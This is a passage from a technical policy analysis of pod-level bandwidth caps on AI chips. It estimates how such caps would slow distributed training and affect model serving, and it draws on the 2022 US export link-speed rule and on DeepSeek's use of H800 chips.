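DiLoCo requires each group to hold a complete copy of the model, along with the gradients and running averages that training needs, and a cap can be designed to exploit this requirement. Lucid Computing assumes 8 bytes per parameter for all of this, which it describes as an aggressive choice, and about 16 for a more conventional method. At 8 bytes, the AI chips in a GB200 rack have enough memory to train a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters. Using the memory of the rack's ordinary processors as well raises the limit to about 3.8 trillion.

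A larger model has to be split across pods, and the usual way would be a pipeline. In training, every token's vector passes forward from pod to pod, and a gradient of the same size comes back. For Llama 3.1 405B, a pod in the middle of the pipeline would receive about 65 KB per token, roughly 31,000 times the size of the token. That ratio is much smaller than the 1.5 million for gradient exchange.

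Scher and Thiergart considered training an unusually narrow model, with vectors of 5,000 numbers, on a pipeline of 128 pods. Their cap of 125 KB/s would let through 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta's Llama run processed 2.6 million tokens per second, so they concluded that training would be about 2,000 times too slow even with compression.

But the model in their example is 128 times as deep as Llama, so each token would take about 128 times as much arithmetic. Even without a cap, the same 16,384 chips could train it at only about 20,000 tokens per second. The slowdown with compression is closer to 16 times, or 32 times if we also count the gradients coming back, so even the strictest proposed cap would fall well short of its 100-fold target.

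Compression of that strength was speculative in 2024, but Pluralis Research has since used it in a complete pretraining run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Each contributor's machine held at most one of the model's seven stages. The method restricts the vectors passed between stages to a small set of possible directions, which compresses them about 100-fold. The model's training error stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model.

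Other ways of splitting a model are becoming possible on slow links. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter MoE model over the internet on 16 separate chips with 48 GB each. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), a compressed form of context parallelism was used to train an 800-million-parameter model on inputs of 132,000 tokens over 300 Mb/s links, with no loss of quality. Without compression, training over those links was more than 20 times slower than on a 100 Gb/s network. Both tests used small models, but larger models may suit slow links better. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that in a pipeline, communication shrinks relative to arithmetic as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of its vectors but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer.

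### Lucid Computing's estimate of 350 times

Lucid Computing designed its cap for this case, where a model is too large for one pod. It considers a secret attempt to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the largest model the pods are meant to serve. It estimates that with a 1 Gb/s cap on each 72-chip rack, training would take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. For training methods designed for ordinary data centres, it estimates that the factor would be at least 1,000.

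The estimate has two main parts. First, the model's training data fill 480 TB, so even if each rack uses all its memory, one copy needs 16 racks. Every token then crosses 15 boundaries forwards and 15 backwards, and each crossing takes up part of the 1 Gb/s limit. Second, the router sends each request to a random pod. Only one rack in 16 holds the stage that a particular vector needs next, so on average the operator has to send the vector 16 times before it reaches a suitable rack. As a formula:

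slowdown = uncapped tokens per second per rack × boundary crossings × bytes per crossing × 16 ÷ cap

Lucid Computing uses 12,000 tokens per second, 30 crossings and 32,768 bytes per crossing, which gives a slowdown of about 1,500-fold. Compressing the vectors to a quarter of their size reduces this to about 370-fold. The company rounds that down to 350 and calls it a conservative minimum, because the calculation assumes no broken machines and no idle time in the pipeline.

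Like the company's estimate of serving traffic, the figure of 12,000 tokens per second wrongly uses a peak arithmetic rate that the rack reaches only with sparsity. At the correct peak, an uncapped rack trains half as fast, so the cap slows it by only about 190 times. Training time under the cap doesn't change, because it depends on the links. Lucid Computing calculates that 10,000 capped racks would still need about four years for a run of 10²⁷ operations.

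The result is much more sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row after the second in this table starts from the corrected figure and changes one of those assumptions.

| Assumption | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Lucid Computing's calculation | 370 times |
| Correct peak rate | 190 times |
| Cap of 10 Gb/s instead of 1 Gb/s | 19 times |
| Requests go to a chosen pod, not a random one | 12 times |
| Vectors compressed 100-fold, not fourfold | 8 times |

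The training slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so doubling the cap halves the slowdown. If an operator negotiates a higher cap to serve images or load models faster, the protection against training shrinks by the same factor.

Random routing provides a factor of 16 of the protection, but it is the part of the design that most burdens anyone who serves agents, because it makes their stored conversations nearly useless. A regulator who dropped it for that reason would need a cap of about 60 Mb/s (7.5 MB/s) to restore the original protection. A rack that specialises in prefill needs about that much for raw text.

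The compression assumption looks the weakest. Lucid Computing considers even eightfold compression unproven for frontier pretraining, but the Pluralis run achieved about 100-fold. That model was about 7,000 times smaller than the one in Lucid's example, and compression that strong might harm a very large model. Still, 350 is a poor lower bound, because a published run has used compression 25 times stronger than the bound allows. Lucid has not yet built or tested the design, and it acknowledges that new training methods could shrink the margin.

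The penalty also depends on the size of the forbidden model. If that model were only twice as large as the served model, its training data would fit in about three or four racks, and there would be far fewer crossings and much less overhead from random routing. Lucid Computing does not claim that its cap prevents anyone from training models that fit in a single pod.

### Training inside one pod

A single rack can do a substantial amount of training without sending anything across its edge. For a GB200 rack that runs for three months:

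72 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 40% × 7.8 million seconds = 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The second figure is the chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The third is the share of that peak that training sustains. Lucid Computing cites 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B and 36 to 41% for INTELLECT-1. Both ranges are high for 8-bit training, because the chips compute faster and spend a larger share of their time waiting for memory. If training sustained 20% of the peak, the rack would do about 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

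DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one rack about nine months. The rack's AI chips have 13.4 TB of memory, enough for the roughly 5.4 TB that training would need at 8 bytes for each of the model's parameters, including those not used for a given token.

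| Training run | Operations | Time on one rack at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5 weeks |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
| Lucid Computing's example of a frontier run | 10²⁷ | 220 years |

Marin is an open research project whose newest model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a training set of 18 trillion tokens and calls the run the largest of its kind conducted in the open. So a cap that confined every operator to single racks would still allow models that were near the frontier in late 2024, although each would take most of a year to train. It would rule out a 10²⁷-operation run unless the operator found a way to combine racks.

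Pod size matters here as much as the cap on bandwidth leaving the pod. A pod of 256 such chips, the maximum in the BIS example, would do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, more than DeepSeek-V3's entire pretraining. BIS intended to allow small and medium-sized training, but a fixed number of chips can do more training with each chip generation. Serving also favors larger pods, because large MoE models are cheapest to run on dozens of chips with fast links. A limit on pod size alone can therefore prevent training on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 only if it makes pods too small to serve such models efficiently.

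An operator with many pods can also train a separate model in each. This does not produce one larger model, but it is enough for most experiments and for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that LoRA greatly reduces the traffic between machines, because the copies of the model exchange gradients only for the additional weights.

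### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, to make models better at reasoning and acting as agents. The model generates many answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Generating those answers is inference, so a pod doing it has almost the same traffic as a pod serving customers.

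According to Epoch AI, adjusting the weights needs about twice as many operations per token as generating the answers, but generation takes longer because memory speed limits it, as in any decode. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with the help of chips around the world, the machines generating answers used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights. This was partly because the system discarded groups of answers that had all received the same score, since the model could learn nothing from them. Generation, which a pod cap is meant to leave unaffected, therefore made up about 80% of the computation.

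The generating pods need new weights from time to time. Ideally, they would always use the latest version of the model, but developers often let them use one that is 2 to 5 steps old. This lets the pods keep generating while the new weights are transferred.

| Limit at the pod's edge | 32 billion parameters, two bytes each | 671 billion parameters, one byte each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
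| 1 Gb/s | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | 6 days | 62 days |

If a training step took 20 minutes, using weights up to five steps old would leave 100 minutes for the transfer. That would be just enough time to send the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 under a 1 Gb/s cap, but a 125 KB/s cap would make frequent updates impossible. If the cap applied only to outgoing traffic, the generating pods could receive new weights quickly, but the pod that adjusts the weights would still take the times in the table to send them.

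Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model, so a cap that prevented developers from pretraining larger models would still limit what reinforcement learning could achieve. If more than one pod adjusts the weights, those pods also have to exchange gradients. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, one pod adjusting weights could keep four others busy generating answers, and a larger run would need either low-communication methods or a higher share of generation. Scher and Thiergart warn that bandwidth limits may not slow pretraining much either if developers come to spend most of their computation on having models write the text that later models learn from.

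## What happened when the United States limited the link speed of exported chips

The US export rule of October 2022 is the only real-world trial of a per-chip cap on link speed. NVIDIA slowed the links on two of its chips so it could keep selling them in China. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, to train and then serve one of the best open models of its time.

### The rule and the two chips made to fit it

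BIS required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had both a total link speed of at least 600 GB/s and a computing score of at least 4,800. The total link speed included both directions and every connection except those to memory. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scored 4,800. BIS intended to refuse most licences, but a chip below either threshold did not need one under this part of the rule.

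For Iran, Syria and North Korea, the rule added a much lower threshold of 150 GB/s, and a chip could be controlled for its link speed alone. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. BIS did not distinguish between training a model and serving it when stating this aim.

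NVIDIA's leading chip in China, the A100, had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. A month after the rule appeared, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese server makers were advertising a replacement, the A800, with 400 GB/s. NVIDIA's datasheet for the workstation version confirms the figure. It also lists an arithmetic speed that gives a score of about 4,990, so the A800 was exempt from the rule only because of its slower links. The rule also covered chips that a buyer could program to reach 600 GB/s, so the slowdown had to be permanent. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 could not be reprogrammed this way.

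For the next generation, NVIDIA cut the H100's NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s and named the new version the H800. The chip's PCIe connection to the server's ordinary processors and network cards adds 128 GB/s. The total of 528 GB/s is still under the limit.

The H800's NVLink runs at 200 GB/s in each direction, of which Zhao and colleagues say about 160 GB/s is achievable. That is less than half the H100's speed, but still fast for serving. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 405B split over eight chips, reducing link speed from 450 GB/s to 200 GB/s would lengthen a decode step for 64 conversations from about 19 ms to 21 ms, and prefill of an 8,000-token input from about 3.5 seconds to 3.8 seconds.

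The rule did not slow the network between servers. Each of DeepSeek's H800 servers had eight InfiniBand cards, one per chip, and each card ran at the usual 50 GB/s in each direction. Zhao and colleagues write that they installed these cards to compensate for the slower NVLink.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took less than two months and used 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final training stages took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and test runs.

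The engineers changed both the training software and the model to suit the links:

- They avoided tensor parallelism in training, because it is inefficient on the H800's reduced NVLink. Careful use of memory made it possible to do without it.
- They split the model's layers into a pipeline and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to overlap computation with communication. The report claims that this hid nearly all the expert traffic.
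- They restricted which experts a token may use. The 256 experts of each layer form eight groups, each on its own server, and the router may pick experts from at most four groups.

Limiting each token's experts to four servers cuts its transfers over InfiniBand from as many as eight to at most four, because the token crosses that network only once per server. NVLink, which is about four times as fast as the InfiniBand card even on an H800, carries the remaining transfers.

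During training, these methods used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for communication instead of arithmetic. The researchers also tried a more compact number format for the results that experts send back. On models with about 7 billion parameters, a 10-bit version was about as accurate as the usual 16 bits. But encoding and decoding the numbers could add 50 to 100% to the time for the exchange, so the researchers did not adopt the format. An operator under a tighter cap would depend on such formats much more, and would probably want chips that encode and decode them in hardware.

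The overall effect of the slower links on DeepSeek's training speed is hard to measure. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and each chip averaged about 340 trillion per second, which is about 35% of its 16-bit peak or 17% of its 8-bit peak. Meta reached 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak when training Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which should in principle have been faster than a 16-bit run, so it fell further short of the hardware's limit than Meta did. But an MoE model is also harder to run efficiently than a dense one, and the effect of the links can't be separated from that of the architecture without the same run on H100s.

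The number of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than their link speed did. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the deployment to just over 2,000.

### Serving V3 and R1 on the same chips

DeepSeek also used H800s to serve V3 and its reasoning model R1. In early 2025 it published figures for one full day of serving these models, which are among the most detailed production data any large AI company has released. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives the throughput per server, and Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* covers the number of servers and the finances.

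| DeepSeek's service, 27–28 February 2025 | |
|---|---|
| H800s in use | 1,814 on average, 2,224 at the peak |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 56.3% came from stored caches |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed for each user | 20–22 tokens per second |
| Prefill, per eight-chip server | 73,700 tokens per second, including cached ones |
| Decode, per eight-chip server | 14,800 tokens per second |
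| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Theoretical revenue | $562,027 |

The revenue is theoretical because it is calculated as if every token were billed at R1's rates. DeepSeek's real income was lower because V3 was cheaper and much of the traffic earned nothing. The cost covers only chip rental and works out at about 52 cents per million output tokens, including all the prefill. If slower links had doubled the number of chips DeepSeek needed, the theoretical revenue would still have been more than three times the cost.

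According to Zuo and colleagues, DeepSeek ran prefill on groups of 32 chips with nine routed experts per chip, and decode with two per chip. The 256 experts and 32 spare copies make 288, so a decode group must have had 144 chips. Dividing the day's tokens by the speed per server suggests that about 95 servers did prefill and 131 did decode. A pod with one decode group and three prefill groups would come close to that ratio and need 240 H800s, just within the 256 accelerators of the BIS pod proposal. Newer chips have more memory, so a pod of them could be smaller.

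DeepSeek's H800s each averaged 1,850 tokens per second during decode over a day of real traffic. At about 10 MB of expert traffic per token, each had to send about 18.5 GB/s. LMSYS got about 2,800 tokens per second from each H100, but it ran a benchmark with fixed-length inputs, so the comparison does not show that full-speed NVLink makes decode 50% faster.

The slowed NVLink connections carried little of this traffic. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's online service sends all the data for the experts through the network cards, even between chips in the same server, because forwarding it over NVLink would occupy processing blocks that the chip needs for arithmetic. Some parts of the serving system still used tensor parallelism, which relies on NVLink, to shorten the time per token. But the most demanding exchange in MoE serving went over a network that the US rule did not limit.

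Prefill came closer to the limit of that network. Excluding cached tokens, each H800 processed 4,026 input tokens per second. If all the expert traffic for those tokens went through the network card, it would total about 40 GB/s, the speed Zhao and colleagues expect from a 50 GB/s card in practice. For this service, a slower InfiniBand card would probably have reduced throughput sooner than a further cut to NVLink.

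Zhao and colleagues also note that loading stored KV caches from the server's ordinary memory can take tens of gigabytes per second over PCIe, which the network card shares. When the two compete for bandwidth, users see sudden delays. Cache loading counts toward a limit like the one of 2022, because the data reaches the AI chip through the server's processor. A much tighter limit of the same type would therefore slow cache reuse even inside a single server.

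### Why BIS dropped the link-speed test

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using link speed to decide which chips needed an export licence. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cites public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, BIS says it had learned that some chips outside the old limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around the parameter that BIS dropped.

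The new rule kept the threshold of 4,800 for computing power, now under the name total processing performance, and made it sufficient by itself. That covered the A800 and the H800 at once, whatever their link speed. (In one reply to a public comment, BIS writes that it is keeping the link-speed parameter, but the revised list of conditions has none.)

BIS also added a test of performance density, defined as total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, three chips with a score of 1,700 each would together exceed the threshold for a single chip, though none reaches it alone. Under the density test, a chip with a score of 1,600 or more needs a licence if its area is small enough. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the purpose was to prevent buyers from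 stringing chips together to get similar performance.

Limiting link speed is in theory the more direct way to stop people from combining chips. BIS had tried this and found that the slowed chips were still good enough for training, so it limited what each chip could contribute instead. It remained open to bandwidth limits, and the same document asked for proposals for a pod cap. A year later, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommended research on bandwidth limits that the exporter could update after the sale. A fixed limit would lock in one approach for a generation of hardware, even if training methods changed.

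### The H20 and the rules that followed

The H20, NVIDIA's next chip for China after the H800, has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and faster memory than the H800, but much less computing power. Its total processing performance is about 2,370, just under 2,400, the threshold at which the 2023 rule began to restrict chips of its performance density.

| Chip | Link speed, both directions | Memory speed | Total processing performance |
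|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (workstation version) | 400 GB/s | 1.5 TB/s | about 4,990 |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | about 15,800 |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | about 2,370 |
| H200 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | about 15,800 |

By this measure, matching the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 would take about 13,700 H20s. Decode loses much less speed, because it depends mainly on memory speed. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) simulated one layer of GPT-3 with a batch of eight. A design with less computing hardware than the A100's processor took 3.25 times as long for prefill but was only 0.1% slower in decode. *SPAD* (2025) proposes a decode chip 36% smaller than an H100, mainly because it has less arithmetic hardware and smaller on-chip caches. In simulation it kept 97% of the H100's decode performance on average, though it could fall behind with batches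 of 256 or more. Large MoE services use batches of that size, so the H20's limited computing power may slow their decoding more than these results suggest.

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for chip designs that comply with the US limits on processing performance, performance density and device bandwidth. Their best designs were 4% faster in prefill and 27% faster in decode than a restricted chip. Designers can therefore improve decode considerably within the limits but can do little for prefill, which fits the simulations.

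Ning and Wentzlaff also argue that theoretical computing power is a poor guide to how well a chip will run a model. When they combined it with limits on specific design features, chips with similar specifications also performed similarly, with a spread in performance up to 42.4 times narrower than for computing power alone. This supports regulating several properties together, but does not favour link speed in particular.

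In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 already complied with the limits on arithmetic, so the government had to base the restriction on other features, and NVIDIA had left the chip's memory and links at full speed. The government began granting licences for the H20 that summer.

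BIS then dropped link speed from its criteria again. In January 2026, it announced that it would consider exports of chips like the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 easily meets both conditions. NVIDIA lists its NVLink at 900 GB/s, well over the 2022 limit, but that no longer disqualifies it.

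### How tight the cap was

The 2022 cap allowed just under 300 GB/s in each direction, about 300 times the 1 GB/s discussed in later proposals. Even the H800's 200 GB/s is more than the 150 GB/s at which chips of this generation lost little performance in many of the Berkeley model's decode scenarios. DeepSeek's success with the H800 is therefore unsurprising, and it provides very little evidence about the effects of caps of a few gigabytes per second.

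DeepSeek's case casts doubt on the idea that some limit on per-chip speed could stop training without also hampering serving. Its training and serving systems both sent their expert traffic over the same 50 GB/s network cards. To interfere seriously with either, the US government would have had to slow those cards too, which would have affected both.

A per-chip cap of 1 GB/s on all connections would have made the service that DeepSeek described unprofitable. With the same division of experts, each chip could decode at most 100 tokens per second instead of 1,850. The cost of the decode chips would then have risen from roughly $50,000 of the day's $87,072 to about $930,000, well above even the theoretical revenue. DeepSeek could have looked for another way to divide the model, but one copy needs at least nine H800s, and most alternatives would have given users slower answers.

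## How to set a cap, and what each choice costs

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that five of the eight proposals they compared for international agreements on AI would restrict bandwidth or latency. To turn such a restriction into a working pod cap, a regulator has to choose a pod size and a bandwidth limit at the pod's edge. It can base both on the services it wants to protect.

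### The procedure

1. Name the largest model that the chips should be able to serve, and the products to protect, with their speed targets and context lengths. Include smaller models that will run on the same pods, because they can produce more traffic than the largest one.
2. Find the smallest pod. Add the model's weights to the KV caches of all the conversations that must stay open, and divide by the memory of one chip.
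3. Add chips until the batches are large enough for an acceptable cost per token.
4. Calculate the traffic at the pod's edge, separately for each direction, from the product that needs the most.
5. Add headroom for busy minutes and for faster software.
6. Decide how a model gets into the pod and how the pod recovers from a crash.
7. Calculate how much the cap slows the training run that the rule should prevent, assuming the best published methods for training over slow links. If the slowdown is too small, return to the first step and give up a product.
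8. Fix a date for review.

The first six steps determine what serving needs before taking training into account. A regulator that starts with training may choose a cap that looks strict and learn only later which products it has ruled out.

### Two models in pods of three sizes

The examples below use GB200 chips, which have about 186 GB of memory each and read it at about 8 TB/s. The two models are DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the hypothetical 6-trillion-parameter model from Lucid Computing's design. Both use one byte per weight and 70 KB of cache per token, and each conversation has 100,000 tokens. The examples with a 128-chip pod assume fast links among all its chips, though the pod would take up more than one of today's GB200 racks.

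| | 8 chips | 72 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the AI chips | 1.5 TB | 13.4 TB | 23.8 TB |
| Conversations that fit, 671 billion parameters | 115 | 1,800 | 3,300 |
| Conversations that fit, 6 trillion parameters | model does not fit | 1,050 | 2,500 |
| Time to read the weights once, 671 billion | 10 ms | 1.2 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Time to read the weights once, 6 trillion | – | 10 ms | 6 ms |
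| Largest model the pod can train, at 8 bytes per parameter | 0.19 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| Operations in three months of training | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model needs at least four chips for its weights, and the larger one needs 33. Storing the larger model at half a byte per weight reduces that to 17, which is still more than twice as many chips as the small pod has. Eight Rubin chips could not hold it either.

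A pod only just big enough to hold a model is rarely economical. When 72 chips share a model with 6 trillion parameters, each holds about 83 GB of weights, almost the same as when eight chips share DeepSeek-R1. SemiAnalysis found that a 72-chip rack produced up to 4.4 times as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens per chip as eight-chip servers when users wanted fast answers. The larger model may therefore be as constrained in one rack as DeepSeek-R1 is in one server. The comparison is rough because the two models would divide their experts differently, but it suggests that 72 chips is close to the minimum for the larger model.

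Separating prefill from decode leaves even less memory for conversations, because each stage needs its own copy of the weights. Two copies of the larger model take up 12 TB, so 72 chips have room for only about 200 long conversations, compared with almost 1,700 on 128 chips. The operator could store each weight in half a byte, if quality allowed, or run both stages on the same chips at a higher cost.

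The larger pod also permits more training. A 128-chip pod could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months without exchanging data with other pods. A 72-chip pod would need nine months, and an eight-chip pod lacks the memory. Better chips do not remove this conflict between allowing serving and limiting training. Serving takes about two bytes of memory per parameter, half of them for caches, while training takes about eight. A pod can therefore train a model roughly a quarter as large as the largest one it serves comfortably, or more than half as large if training also uses the memory of the rack's CPUs.

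Pod size also doesn't strictly limit which models an operator can serve. Scher and Thiergart point out that a small model with long inputs can take up as much memory as a large model with short ones. A 72-chip pod approved for serving 1,800 long conversations with DeepSeek-R1 could also serve the 6-trillion-parameter model.

### Traffic, headroom and loading

The smaller model needs the higher cap. The next table assumes every chip does prefill at full speed, with four bytes per token and a threefold allowance for overhead. It uses the rate LMSYS measured for DeepSeek's models and the corrected version of Lucid Computing's estimate for the larger model. The second pair of rows assumes coding agents that resend the whole conversation with each request, with 92.6% of it already cached.

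| Incoming traffic | 8 chips | 72 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 671 billion parameters | 2.5 MB/s | 23 MB/s | 40 MB/s |
| Text, 6 trillion parameters | – | 2.7 MB/s | 4.8 MB/s |
| Agents, 671 billion parameters | 34 MB/s | 305 MB/s | 540 MB/s |
| Agents, 6 trillion parameters | – | 36 MB/s | 65 MB/s |

These are upper limits, and the agent figures for the smaller model are probably well above what a real pod would need, because prefill slows down on long inputs. Even so, a regulator that considered only the largest model would set the cap too low for the smaller one. With the requirement doubled for headroom, a 72-chip pod that handles only text needs about 43 Mb/s for the larger model and 360 Mb/s for the smaller. Separate caps for the two services would keep the first cap tight, but the operator could no longer move racks freely between them.

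Agents that resend the whole conversation would push the smaller model's traffic past 1 Gb/s. Keeping each conversation's text in the pod that served it reduces traffic to the figures for plain text. However, a router must then send the user back to the same pod, which weakens the protection against training.

A cap that closely fits the traffic slows loading. At 360 Mb/s, the smaller model takes about four hours to load. At 43 Mb/s, the larger one takes 13 days, so its operator would need a trusted loading server or scheduled periods of fast access.

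Keeping an approved copy on drives inside the pod would speed up recovery from a crash, but writing the copy can be slow. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes filling a 1 TB drive to see how quickly the firm could erase a server's memory. The drive was advertised at 4,000 MB/s but averaged only about 170 MB/s. Writing 6 TB to such drives one at a time would take about ten hours, nearly as long as sending it through a 1 Gb/s link.

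Drives also affect how well the cap restrains training. Amodo Design estimates that a rack has 500 TB to overwrite, most of it on drives. Lucid Computing wants to prevent the training of a 60-trillion-parameter model, whose weights, gradients and running averages would take up slightly less than that, 480 TB. Training from drives would be very slow, but Lucid Computing's calculation allows each rack only about 30 TB of memory in total. A regulator that relies on this calculation has to remove most of the drives or count them.

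### How much the result slows training

Lucid Computing's formula also works for other pod sizes. The table applies it to a model ten times as large as the one the pods serve, with a 1 Gb/s cap on each pod, random routing and fourfold compression. The calculation uses the corrected chip speed and includes the ordinary processors' memory.

| Model the rule should prevent | 8-chip pods | 72-chip pods | 128-chip pods |
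|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 trillion parameters | 220 times slower | 15 times slower | fits in one pod |
| 60 trillion parameters | pods cannot serve the 6-trillion model | 190 times slower | 100 times slower |

Larger pods therefore weaken the cap's protection. With pods of 72 chips, DeepSeek-R1 is cheap to serve, but the cap slows the training of a model ten times its size by a factor of only about 15. Pods of 128 chips could each hold a complete copy of the larger model, along with the gradients and running averages needed for training, and train it together using low-communication methods. At the compression Covenant AI used, each update would be about 180 GB and take 25 minutes to send. Covenant's participants computed for 20 minutes between exchanges, so the cap would slow training by only a small factor.

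For the 60-trillion-parameter model, most of the slowdown depends on random routing and on the limits of compression. If conversations can return to the same pod and compression reaches the 100-fold that Pluralis Research achieved with a much smaller model, the formula gives no slowdown for 72-chip pods at 1 Gb/s. Restoring a 100-fold slowdown would then take a cap of about 0.6 MB/s. That is less than the 0.9 MB/s that the 60-trillion-parameter model's text alone takes up before overhead, though more than the 0.45 MB/s it takes up if the operator sends only token IDs.

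Random routing also needs supervision, because an operator could place all the pods holding one part of a model behind the same router. Lucid Computing calls this the most important remaining risk. Choosing randomly among those pods would not hinder training, and Lucid's estimate of the slowdown would fall to as little as 25 times, or about 12 with the corrected chip speed. Lucid proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, an operator training in secret would have to move 14 to 30 TB into each pod again, which takes 30 to 70 hours at 1 Gb/s.

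### Why two proposals differ by a factor of 1,000

Scher and Thiergart's limit is 1 Mb/s for 128 chips, and Lucid Computing's is 1 Gb/s for 72 chips. Four assumptions about serving account for the whole difference.

| Assumption | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per second for the pod | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token of text | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
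| Heaviest load, compared with raw text | the same (text only) | 33 times (mostly images) | 33 |
| Cap compared with the heaviest load | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 |

Images determine the final limit because they need up to 60 MB/s. Text traffic reaches only 5 or 6 MB/s even with Lucid Computing's threefold allowance for encryption and message formats, so the allowance doesn't affect the limit. If separate pods handled images, the same method would give a limit of about 100 Mb/s for text, and the training slowdown would be ten times as large.

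The two proposals also guard against different kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart consider a run in which many pods each hold a full copy of a model, train it, and exchange compressed updates. Their cap is meant to slow such a run about 100-fold. Lucid Computing's cap would let it proceed at full speed, because the company's target is a model too large for any single pod. Raising the cap from 1 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s therefore gives up the attempt to stop several pods from jointly training a model that each can hold.

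Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default between these two, at 1 to 10 Mb/s. They chose it mainly from their test results and by inspecting the graphs by eye, and they acknowledge that this won't produce the most accurate threshold. They would like a way to calculate a limit without first running every workload for a long time. The procedure above does that for text, but its result is only as accurate as the token rates used.

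### What each cap does to each kind of work

The next table compares four caps. "Measured" results come from real hardware, "modelled" results from simulation, and "calculated" results from arithmetic on published speeds. The per-chip figures for dense models and long inputs are for Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s.

| Cap | Dense models | MoE models | Long inputs | Separate prefill and decode | Images and video | Agents |
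|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 GB/s per chip | Decode step of 21 ms instead of 19 (calculated) | DeepSeek ran a large service on H800s (measured) | First token about 10% later (calculated) | Worked in the same service (measured) | Little or no loss (calculated) | Little loss (calculated) |
| 50 GB/s per chip | 35 ms instead of 19, or 26 with 8-bit communication (calculated) | Lower throughput on Hopper chips (modelled); GB200 chips lose more than half (calculated) | 5.5 s instead of 3.5 for 8,000 tokens (calculated) | Cache transfer needs under 4% of the link (calculated) | Little or no loss (calculated) | Slower prefill after each tool call (calculated) |
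| Fast pod, 1 Gb/s outside | No loss if the model fits (calculated) | No loss if the pod is large; 8 chips can give a quarter of a rack's tokens per chip (measured) | No loss within a pod; splitting an input across pods is slower than using one (calculated) | 1% loss with 72 chips, 33% with 16 (calculated) | Video fits; images may need compression (calculated) | Little loss if users return to the same pod; up to 13.5 times the prefill if not (calculated) |
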